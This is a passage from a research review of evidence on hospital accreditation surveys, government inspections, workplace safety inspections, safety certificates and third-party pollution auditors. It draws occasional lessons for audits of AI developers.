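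The study therefore shows most clearly that record-keeping changes in response to a survey. It is less clear how much care changes, because a doctor may explain the risks of an anaesthetic properly and forget the form, or complete the form after a hurried explanation. The time-out result is the most worrying because skipping the time-out removes a safeguard against operating on the wrong patient, although the auditors again had only the records as evidence.

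In *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues tested whether repeated surveys reduce these swings. They tracked 27 measures at a 650-bed public hospital in the same city for eight years.

| Period | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Before the first survey (2008) | 89.2% |
| After the first survey | 95.2% |
| After the second survey (2011) | 96.3% |
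| After the third survey (2014) | 97.4% |

Compliance rose before the first survey, and the trend then levelled off without an immediate drop. Compliance did not change significantly around the second and third surveys, though it should have risen before each one and fallen afterwards if staff had let their work slip between visits. It also varied less from month to month after each successive survey, which Devkaran and colleagues take as a sign that the hospital had become more reliable.

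That may be right, but a hospital that averages 97% has only three points left to gain, so its scores have less room to vary. The study also had no comparison hospital, and many hospitals may have improved their records over those eight years without any surveys. There is little independent work to compare it with, since three of the four studies that used this statistical method in the review by Vuohijoki and colleagues came from the same research group.

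### A trial of surveys with and without notice

If hospitals behave better when they expect surveyors, unannounced visits should find more faults. In 2014 Denmark's accreditor decided to test this before choosing how to run its next round of surveys. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the resulting randomised trial, in which 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals took part.

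Every hospital in the trial received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and was deliberately left to assume that the survey would take place in the two days before it. The surveyors came on those two days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. Teams of one doctor and one nurse spent two days at each hospital, checking 113 indicators in every department they visited. The same nine surveyors, in randomly assigned teams, covered both groups.

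In a Danish comparison of hospital surveys with and without notice, hospitals complied fully in 96.0% of checks without notice and 96.5% with notice. Estimated compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower without notice (95% confidence interval: 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Compliance with the standards most critical to patient safety did not differ significantly either, and Denmark kept its announced surveys.

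The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of five percentage points, which the interval rules out. But both groups had so few shortfalls that a small difference in points could still be a large proportional difference. The announced surveys found shortfalls in 3.5% of checks. The interval allows for a rate 2.5 points higher in the unannounced surveys, which would be about 70% more shortfalls.

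The trial was also less precise than its 16,202 measurements suggest, because measurements from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. The usual correction is:

effective number = number of measurements / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of measurements per hospital, about 704, and ρ is the correlation between measurements within a hospital. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.01 but found 0.11. By this formula, the trial had about as much information as 207 independent measurements, rather than the roughly 2,000 implied by the assumed correlation. Ehlers and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the 23 hospitals, but their interval may still be too narrow because there were so few hospitals.

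A bigger problem for the trial is that neither group had much reason to prepare. The accreditor had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect any hospital's accreditation. Many Danish doctors already resented accreditation as a burden, and managers who knew the date may have done nothing. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours of this strategy but could not confirm them. The hospitals without notice expected a visit three months later, so some may have started preparing. Either behaviour would make the two groups look more alike than they would in a real accreditation round.

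Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, in *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*, got a somewhat different result in Australia. They gave 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices two days' notice of a survey and compared the ratings with those from each one's last ordinary survey. The ratings were similar overall, but more organisations fell below the accreditation threshold at short notice, mainly because of differences in clinical standards. Devkaran and colleagues cite this study as showing that non-compliance was no higher at short notice, which is hard to reconcile with the greater number of failures.

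The Australian evidence is weaker than the Danish evidence because the organisations volunteered, were not randomly assigned, and were each surveyed at two different times. But the difference between clinical and administrative standards is plausible, since a busy ward can change a great deal within a few days, unlike a policy on handling complaints.

The Danish trial and the American mortality study are compatible because they tested different things. In both Danish groups, staff knew about the surveyors once they arrived, so any effect of being watched would have raised both groups' scores. The trial therefore isolated the effect of notice when little was at stake. All the visits in the mortality study were unannounced, so it isolated the effect of the surveyors' presence. At the Abu Dhabi hospitals, staff knew the date and accreditation depended on the result, which gave them the most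 reason to prepare.

### Notice, frequency and length

Surprise visits can prevent a special effort before a visit but not during it. They are probably most useful where performance is poor. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1996 study of US childcare centres, in which inspectors made surprise visits within six months of an announced one. Centres that had done well the first time did about as well again, while those that had done poorly did even worse. The decline is striking because a centre with an unusually bad first result would normally look better the second time by chance. Hinchcliff and colleagues suggest using surprise visits to follow up on standards an organisation did poorly on. They also warn that someone may tip off the organisation.

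More frequent visits would help mainly if the prospect of one kept staff careful in between, because surveyors would still be present for little of the year. A hospital surveyed for one week every three years is observed less than 1% of the time, and a yearly visit would raise this to only about 2%. The mortality study is discouraging about care between visits, because the hospitals knew that surveyors could arrive unannounced and patients were still slightly more likely to die if admitted in an ordinary week than during a survey week. The larger Abu Dhabi hospital is a more hopeful example, but mostly for record-keeping.

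None of these studies varied the length of the visit. Staff might relax into their usual habits if surveyors stayed for a month, but the surveyors would also have more time to befriend them. Examining records from before the visit is a cheaper way to learn how a hospital behaves in ordinary weeks. The Joint Commission's international arm requires four months of compliance records before a survey, which gives hospitals a reason to improve at least that early.

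Medicare used to rate nursing homes' staffing on what the homes reported for the two weeks before an inspection. According to California Healthline, homes sometimes anticipated the date and could bring in extra staff. In April 2018 Medicare switched to daily payroll records. In the records for the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes reported no registered nurse at work on at least one day.

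## Government inspections of hospital care in Norway and England

Between 2016 and 2018, Norway's health regulator inspected how the emergency departments of 24 hospitals treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It read old patient records, which partly avoided the problem of hospitals making a special effort during visits. England's regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), has inspected much more broadly, sending large teams to rate whole hospital organisations on matters such as safety and leadership.

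### The Norwegian sepsis campaign

The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision chose to inspect sepsis care because earlier inspections had found dangerous delays in emergency departments. Patients with sepsis should preferably receive antibiotics within an hour of arrival. Six regional teams each inspected four hospitals, and every team included an independent senior hospital doctor.

A team announced its visit two to six months ahead and asked the hospital for documents. It also read the records of 66 patients who had arrived with signs of sepsis, 33 from before October 2015 and 33 from just before the visit. The inspectors noted when staff first assessed how urgent each case was, when a doctor examined the patient, when staff measured vital signs and took blood, and when antibiotics started. They then spent two days at the hospital, where they interviewed managers and clinical staff and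 presented preliminary findings. Their final report went online, and managers had to plan and carry out improvements. After 8 and 14 months the inspectors read another 33 records, met the managers and gave written feedback.

The regulator had not announced the campaign before October 2015, so staff could not have treated the earliest patients differently because of it. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly ask for test logs from releases that predate the audit.

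The teams found breaches of the regulations at every hospital. *External inspections of healthcare organizations* (Husabø, 2021) reports that at baseline only 25% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, and doctors examined 45% of patients as quickly as their condition required. According to the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *No time to loose* (2018), leaders at most of the hospital trusts lacked adequate data on whether patients got help quickly enough. Inspectors who had reviewed a few dozen records therefore often knew more about these delays than the hospitals' managers did.

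### What changed after the inspections

*Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment* (Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues, 2020) used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually receives the intervention, but in random order, so the sites still waiting serve as a comparison. A computer randomly assigned each team an eight-week slot between April 2016 and March 2017. If all Norwegian hospitals were getting faster at treating sepsis anyway, those still waiting for an inspection should have improved too.

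A simple model for such a study is:

log odds of timely care = hospital effect + year effect + θ × inspected

"Inspected" is 1 for patients who arrived after their hospital's inspection and 0 for earlier ones. The odds ratio for the inspection is e^θ, and a value above 1 means timely care became more likely. The study covered 7,407 patients and had treatment details for 3,082 of them. Five of its 11 process measures improved significantly.

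| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's examination on time | 1.28 | 1.07 to 1.53 |
| All vital signs measured within an hour | 1.78 | 1.10 to 2.87 |
| Lactate measured within an hour | 2.75 | 1.83 to 4.15 |
| Adequate observation | 2.20 | 1.51 to 3.20 |
| Antibiotics within an hour | 2.16 | 1.83 to 2.55 |

Doctors measure lactate in the blood to help recognise severe sepsis. For antibiotics, an odds ratio of 2.16 would raise the share of patients treated within an hour from 25% to about 42%, a large improvement that still leaves most patients waiting too long. The regulator, Helsetilsynet, was not satisfied either. *Nøkkelen til virkningsfull og varig endring ligger hos virksomhetene* (2019), its follow-up report, says that inspectors could close just under 40% of the cases after 14 months.

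A general trend may also explain part of the antibiotics result. Husabø and colleagues chose the control variables for each measure by how well the model fitted, so some models may not have included a year effect. The intervals for antibiotics and the doctor's examination are much narrower than those for the other three measures, which suggests that those two models had no year effect. If so, the lactate result is less likely than the antibiotics result to reflect a general trend.

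The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 11.1% to 10.5%, even though the later patients were older and more of them had organ failure. The average hospital stay fell from 7.1 to 6.2 days. Both improvements were significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and health, with an odds ratio for death of 0.81. Neither was significant when they also adjusted for the year. The odds ratio for death was then 1.25, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.80, which is too wide to be good evidence of either benefit or harm.

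The design could do little to settle this, because only 1,433 patients came from the period when some hospitals had been inspected and others had not. Most of the rest came from before the first inspection or after the last, and their data are little help in separating the effect of inspection from other changes over time.

The study was also too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths. Suppose 17% of patients received prompt antibiotics because of the inspections, and this cut their risk of dying from 11% to 9%. Overall mortality would then fall by about 0.3 percentage points, but chance alone can easily produce a difference of one percentage point between two groups of about 3,700 patients.

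Raw death rates also don't show whether prompt treatment helps. In Husabø's baseline data, 13.6% of patients who received antibiotics within an hour died, compared with 5.9% of those who waited two to three hours, probably because staff treated the sickest patients first. Researchers still disagree about how much an hour matters for patients who are less severely ill.

### Better care or better records

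The process results are evidence that inspections change more than paperwork. Staff cannot record a lactate result without taking blood, and these results mostly enter the patient's record automatically. Record-keeping did improve after the inspections, so Husabø and colleagues checked whether this could explain the results. Patients with missing entries for diagnostic steps also waited longer for treatment, so a missing entry was more likely to mean slow care than prompt care that nobody had written down. This check is indirect, and the inspectors who read the records knew which ones dated from after their visit.

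One measure got worse. Emergency departments became less likely to send patients to the ward with a written statement of their condition, treatment and next steps. This measure was the closest to paperwork, so a hospital that only tidied its documents should have improved on it. Husabø and colleagues point out that inspectors did not emphasise it and hospitals did not have to report on it afterwards. Staff may have neglected it in favour of what inspectors would check again.

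In preparing for other Norwegian inspections, some organisations changed only their documents. For *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* (2020), Hovlid, Teig and colleagues interviewed 75 inspectors, managers and clinicians about six inspections on subjects such as stroke and nutrition. Managers who prepared without their clinicians tended to read the written guidelines, conclude that care was adequate and update the guidelines. Those who involved clinicians were more likely to examine the care itself and start improving it.

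Helsetilsynet published accounts from two hospitals in the sepsis campaign that show how much work it could take to speed up treatment after an inspection finding. Ullevål hospital in Oslo began by informing and teaching staff about sepsis. In March 2017 it tracked admissions for a week and found that these measures had not had the desired effect. It then set up a dedicated sepsis team. Among patients with a suspected infection and signs of serious illness, the share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 23% to 78%.

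At the university hospital in Tromsø, inspectors found that managers had known about a shortage of doctors in the emergency department and had chosen to do nothing. The hospital hired more doctors and made sure that experienced ones were always present. But its charts showed no further improvement in spotting sepsis early, because nurses followed the hierarchy and always called the least experienced doctor on duty. When the hospital told them to call a more senior doctor for urgent cases, the results improved immediately.

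The habit of calling the most junior doctor is an example of an underlying assumption in Schein's sense. The inspectors' figures revealed the delays, but the hospital discovered this cause only because it kept measuring after the inspectors left. Both accounts come from staff at hospitals that improved, so they show what an inspection can lead to, not what usually happens. Ullevål also took part in a national patient-safety programme and credited its improvement to the inspection and the programme together.

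### Infection inspections in England

Limiting inspections to a narrow subject does not guarantee a measurable improvement. The Healthcare Commission, which regulated English hospitals before the CQC, ran an inspection programme on infections that patients catch in hospital, including MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. A time-series study of all England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals, tested whether the trend in MRSA infections changed.

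Flodgren and colleagues report an estimated 100 fewer cases of infection a quarter three months after the inspections began, with an interval from about 220 fewer to 20 more. At 24 months the estimate was 70 more cases a quarter, with an interval from about 250 fewer to 390 more. Infections were already falling before the inspections, which did not clearly speed up the decline. The health service was also taking other measures against infection, so any separate effect of the inspections is hard to find. The intervals are wide enough that the inspections could have had a useful effect or a harmful one.

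### How well CQC inspectors agree

In 2013 the CQC began to replace detailed checklists with expert judgement. Its teams of staff inspectors, doctors, nurses, managers and patient representatives rated each hospital service on safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. Each rating was outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The CQC then combined these ratings into one for each hospital and one for the whole trust.

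Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, tested whether inspectors judge the same evidence alike. They gave 286 inspectors ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports and asked them to choose a domain and a rating for each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They also simulated groups of five by taking the majority vote among individual answers.

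| Judgement | Individual inspectors | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors mostly agreed on how good or bad something was, but much less on whether it concerned, for example, safety or responsiveness. Even ratings could split almost evenly, as with one extract that 51% rated "requires improvement" and 48% rated "good".

Leadership, the domain closest to safety culture, caused the most trouble in interviews. A medical director on one team said the judgement was "based particularly on what one hears" and was unsure which level of leadership to assess. Inspectors also disagreed about how much credit to give for recent efforts. One team argued over a department that had had three "never events" (serious errors that should not happen) in six months. One member asked how anyone could call it good, while another thought its measures to prevent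 further errors were the best they had ever seen. CQC policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors gave credit for improvement.

The test probably makes inspectors look more consistent than they are in practice, because everyone read the same text, while two teams on a real visit may talk to different people and see different wards. But real teams can discuss their evidence, which may resolve disagreements that a vote cannot. Boyd and colleagues observed some discussions that helped and others that ran short of time or drove members further apart.

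### Ratings compared with routine data

If ratings reflect the quality of care, they should be related to routine data such as deaths, readmissions and staff surveys. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tested this using the indicators the CQC used to decide where to inspect first. They fitted a model to the first half of the trusts rated and used it to predict the overall ratings of the other half. The model was right 24% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

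The model's failure is less damning than it sounds, because the model was unlikely to succeed. It used 57 indicators for about 60 trusts, so it could match almost any set of ratings, including chance patterns. It reproduced every rating in the first half of the trusts but failed on the second half. Guessing "requires improvement" for all 120 trusts would have been right 62% of the time. The CQC had also tended to inspect worse trusts first, so the model was fitted to a different mix of trusts from the one it had to predict.

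The separate models for the five domains are more informative because they fit the first half less closely. Their predictions for the second half were right 44% to 46% of the time, but agreed with the inspectors no better than chance. Allen and colleagues also tried machine-learning methods but found no useful model.

The mismatch between the CQC's indicators and its inspectors' ratings may be due more to the indicators than to the inspectors. The CQC had reduced each indicator to three levels of risk, and 94% of the values in the safety domain were "no evidence of risk". Yet inspectors rated most trusts "requires improvement" for safety. They may have seen problems that the data missed, which is the main reason to send inspectors, or they may have been too harsh.

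### Narrow and broad inspections

There is little good evidence that broad inspections improve care. Husabø lists a 2019 time-series study by Castro-Avila and colleagues among the more rigorous studies of external assessment. These studies have generally found little or no improvement attributable to the assessments. Husabø and colleagues suggest that the sepsis campaign did better because it had a narrow target that mattered to clinicians, gave hospitals reliable data on their performance, and held managers to account at two follow-ups.

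This is plausible, but the English infection programme also had a fairly narrow target, and no study has randomly assigned hospitals to narrow or broad inspections. The follow-ups may have been at least as important as the choice of subject. Trine Olsen, who led the improvement work in Tromsø, wrote that knowing patient records will be reviewed again can keep managers at every level interested in change.

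A narrow inspection also leaves most of a hospital unexamined. A hospital with good sepsis care may still have unsafe surgery, and hospitals that know the subject in advance can concentrate their efforts on it. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing subjects unpredictably and reviewing records that predate the announcement.

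## Random safety inspections and safety certificates in workplaces

Most of the hospital studies could not show whether outside inspection saves lives. The evidence from workplaces is stronger, because American safety regulators have chosen some inspection sites by lottery. Researchers have used these lotteries to test whether inspections prevent harm.

### Random inspections in California

Most safety inspections follow an accident or a complaint, which makes their effect hard to measure. Inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, so comparing the two can make inspections appear harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections appear more useful than they are. A factory that averages five injuries a year but has ten in a bad year will probably have about five the next year, whether or not an inspector comes. If one does come, the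 inspection can appear to have halved the injuries.

A 1993 mandate required California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, to choose some of its inspections at random. The purpose was to improve compliance, not to evaluate inspections, according to a Harvard Business School press release, *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012). But random selection removed both sources of error, because a recent accident did not determine where these inspections took place.

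*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that Cal/OSHA picked at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 that it did not inspect. All were single-site firms in high-hazard industries. The study matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region that was as close to it in size as possible. The table combines the study's results with figures from Levine's (2012) testimony of the same title to a House of Representatives subcommittee.

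| Outcome | Change relative to controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injury claims | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

(The published limits for injuries and costs appear to be in logarithms, and the table converts them to percentages.)

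The lower injury rates lasted for at least four years. Injury costs fell more in percentage terms than the number of injuries, which may mean that severe injuries fell most, but the two confidence intervals overlap. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, and the confidence interval excludes a loss of more than about 0.5%. The sales estimate is much less precise and is compatible with a fall of 8%.

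Levine and colleagues counted workers' compensation claims rather than the injuries in the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand fuller ones, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if it made the workplace safer. After federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

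Employers have less control over workers' compensation claims than over safety manuals, because injured workers file the claims to recover medical costs and lost wages. Employers can still discourage claims, and many injured workers never file one. This under-reporting would distort the comparison only if inspections changed it, and Levine argues that inspections give employers no new reason to record claims differently. Savings appeared in claims above $2,000 as well as smaller ones, which is reassuring because workers with expensive injuries are probably harder to dissuade from claiming.

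Levine calls the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. A US Department of Labor review classes it as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The department's description is more accurate, because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample and had to construct the control group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on their list, and a skipped firm could have ended up in the control group. However, the inspected and control firms had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

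### The federal lottery

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can visit less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year and listed those with the highest injury rates for inspection. When an area office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked a random subset.

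Inspectors arrived unannounced and told the employer that the site had a high injury rate. They walked through the site looking for hazards, then discussed their findings with managers. If they found violations, OSHA typically imposed a fine a few weeks later, and often reduced it if the employer fixed the problem immediately.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. A serious injury here is one that keeps someone off work. The direct comparison between workplaces that the lottery picked and those it passed over shows a smaller difference, about 3.5%. OSHA did not reach all the workplaces it had picked, and it inspected some of the others in later years. The usual correction is:

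effect of an inspection = effect of being picked / (share inspected if picked − share inspected if not picked)

After four years, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces picked and 28% of the others. The correction gives 3.5% / (0.78 − 0.28) = 7%. Johnson and colleagues got the 9% from their own adjustment.

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the study, is more cautious. In the analysis it reports, which the researchers specified in advance, being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% (P = 0.07). It estimates that an actual inspection reduced them by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, without adjusting for later inspections in the control group. It calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The published analysis follows workplaces for one more year, and its standard error implies a P-value of about 0.04, which is only slightly stronger evidence.

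Inspections look like good value. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate of roughly $125,000 in social benefit per inspection, about 35 times what an inspection costs OSHA. If an inspection prevents only 0.8 injuries, the benefit is about $43,000, still more than ten times the cost. Neither calculation subtracts what employers spend on making their workplaces safer.

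The federal injury data are weaker than the Californian claims because employers reported the injuries to OSHA themselves. After an inspection, a manager might hide injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues counted only serious injuries, which are harder to leave out, and OSHA checked a random sample of the reports against employers' logs. When the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the effect of being picked rose slightly, to about 4%. Excluding those workplaces mainly addresses the opposite problem, that inspections lead employers to record more injuries. Employers may therefore still have hidden some injuries, though the researchers found no direct sign of it.

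*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) tested the same programme without using the lottery. Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list with workplaces just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that those above the cutoff were 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected. They estimated that an inspection reduced injuries leading to time off, restricted work or a job transfer by 20% in the following calendar year. They found no effect in later years, and no statistically significant effect when they used only 2007 data.

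In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel present the federal result as broadening their Californian one. The federal result supports the conclusion that inspections prevent injuries, since it comes from different regulators and injury records. However, the close match between the 9% and 9.4% estimates is partly luck, because the federal estimate could reasonably be as low as 4%. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts.

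The threat of a federal inspection did not seem to reduce injuries by itself. Among workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, those just above the cutoff for its inspection list had no fewer injuries than those just below it. But OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector appeared, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. Managers who did not know their risk of inspection had risen had no reason to respond, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a known threat.

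### Safety certificates and the firms that seek them

A company can also invite an outside assessment. OHSAS 18001, a standard that took effect in 1999, sets out how a company should manage health and safety. Private certification bodies check companies against it and issue certificates. Its successor, ISO 45001, has become one of the world's most popular management standards. Both require certain processes and procedures but not a low injury rate.

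*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data and found that certified workplaces were safer than comparable uncertified ones. Part of the difference arose because workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification (a selection effect). The rest may be an improvement caused by certification (a treatment effect).

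Suppose, for example, that workplaces that later obtain a certificate start with 5 injuries per 100 workers, while similar workplaces have 6. After certification, the certified group has 4 and the others still have 6. The gap is now 2 injuries per 100 workers, but 1 of those was there before certification, so only the other could be an effect of it.

Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed over time. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. These reductions are larger than most estimates for inspections, but they are less reliable because certificates were not assigned at random. Managers who decide to take safety seriously may apply for a certificate and buy safer machines in the same year, and matching workplaces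 on their past records cannot account for that decision.

The bias is worse when a scheme admits only firms with good results. Levine's testimony cites OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which require an injury rate below the industry average. If 100 average firms adopted the recommended methods and the methods did nothing, injuries would still fall at some of the firms by chance, and only those firms could join. The members would then appear to have improved because of the programme.

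A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), is less favourable to certificates. It used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had certificates.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference in this comparison was that certified firms did worse on fatal accidents, but deaths are so rare that a few accidents could account for it. After adjustment for industry and size, certified firms had significantly fewer minor accidents. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues consider the relationship between certification and accidents loose because certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation in accident rates. That is a poor reason to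 dismiss an effect, because accidents depend so heavily on chance that even a useful safety measure may explain little of the variation between firms.

The study also found that certificates were more common in dangerous industries, such as construction and metalworking. This can still be consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces seek certificates. Firms in a dangerous industry may be under more pressure to get certified, and the safer firms within that industry may find it easier to do so.

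Certification can make a supplier safer or merely identify it as safe. The difference hardly matters to a buyer choosing a supplier, but it matters to a government considering whether to make certificates compulsory. Once every firm must have a certificate, having one no longer distinguishes the careful firms, so any benefit has to come from certification making firms safer (the treatment effect). The same would apply to AI developers if outside audits became compulsory.

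### The Ali Enterprises certificate

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

Social Accountability International, which developed the SA8000 standard, left inspections to certification bodies that a related organisation accredited. One of these bodies, the Italian company RINA, issued the factory's certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, a company that had no accreditation of its own and was known for approving an unusually high share of factories in Pakistan.

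RINA defended the certificate in a statement on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, saying that the factory had complied with the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had since changed substantially. But Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors would visit. Liberation News, a partisan left-wing outlet, reported that locked doors and barred windows had trapped the workers.

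If RINA is right, the certificate was a poor guide to conditions only two months later, whereas Ahmed's account implies that the auditors saw a factory staff had prepared for them. Additional audits had not solved the problem. The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent company had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained.

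Certifying an unsafe workplace can also remove the pressure to improve it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) includes the argument that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to make the factory safer once it had a certificate. The disaster shows that an assessment can miss hazards that would kill hundreds of people within weeks, though a single case cannot establish how often unsafe factories pass.

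### What separates an inspection from a certificate

| | Random OSHA inspection | Typical safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the site | The regulator, by lottery | The company volunteers |
| Who pays the assessor | The government | The company |
| Notice | None | Usually an agreed date |
| Main subject | Hazards on the site | Procedures and how staff apply them |
| If the assessor finds a fault | Citation and often a fine | The company corrects it or gets no certificate |

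Workplace inspectors have an advantage over assessors of AI developers partly because many workplace hazards are in plain sight. Someone walking through a factory can notice a saw without a guard, but cannot see in the same way whether engineers at an AI developer ignore a worrying test result. Still, the visibility of a hazard such as a locked fire exit helps only if the assessor visits on an ordinary day and has good reason to report it.

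Legal penalties may give employers a reason to act on what inspectors find. Li and Singleton's figures imply that about three-quarters of the additional inspections above the cutoff led to a citation and two-thirds to a penalty. OSHA's fines are fairly small, so they may not be the main reason for the improvement. Levine suggests that inspectors may also help by giving employers information or making them more aware of safety.

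A regulator that chooses which sites to inspect can send inspectors where they are likely to do the most good. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries by ranking workplaces on several years of injuries instead of a single year's rate. Machine-learning predictions would have raised this only to 2.1 or 2.2 times. Conversable Economist still recommends keeping some randomness in the selection, because employers who can predict that they won't be inspected have less reason to be careful.

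No workplace study has varied these features one at a time. If the 20% estimate for OHSAS 18001 is even roughly right, a certificate can help without random selection or a legal penalty. Payment is a particular concern because a certification body that fails too many customers may lose them to a more lenient rival. Researchers have studied this problem in an experiment with auditors of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

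## The Gujarat trial of who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year, in addition to inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happened when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

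### The old system

Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Board. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

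Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors must therefore have skipped some of the measurements. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

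- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Re-measurement.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
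- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy for each pollutant as:

error = (auditor's reading − repeated reading) / standard deviation of repeated readings

They averaged the errors for water and for air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the colleges' on average.

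### False reports of compliance

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 73% of these plants at 75% to 100% of the legal limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had found a plant that clean would have had every reason to report it, so many auditors had probably measured nothing and written down a number that looked safe.

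The table covers all the pollutants. Its figures for the reformed system are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this, the gap still shrank by 19 points, compared with 23 before reweighting.

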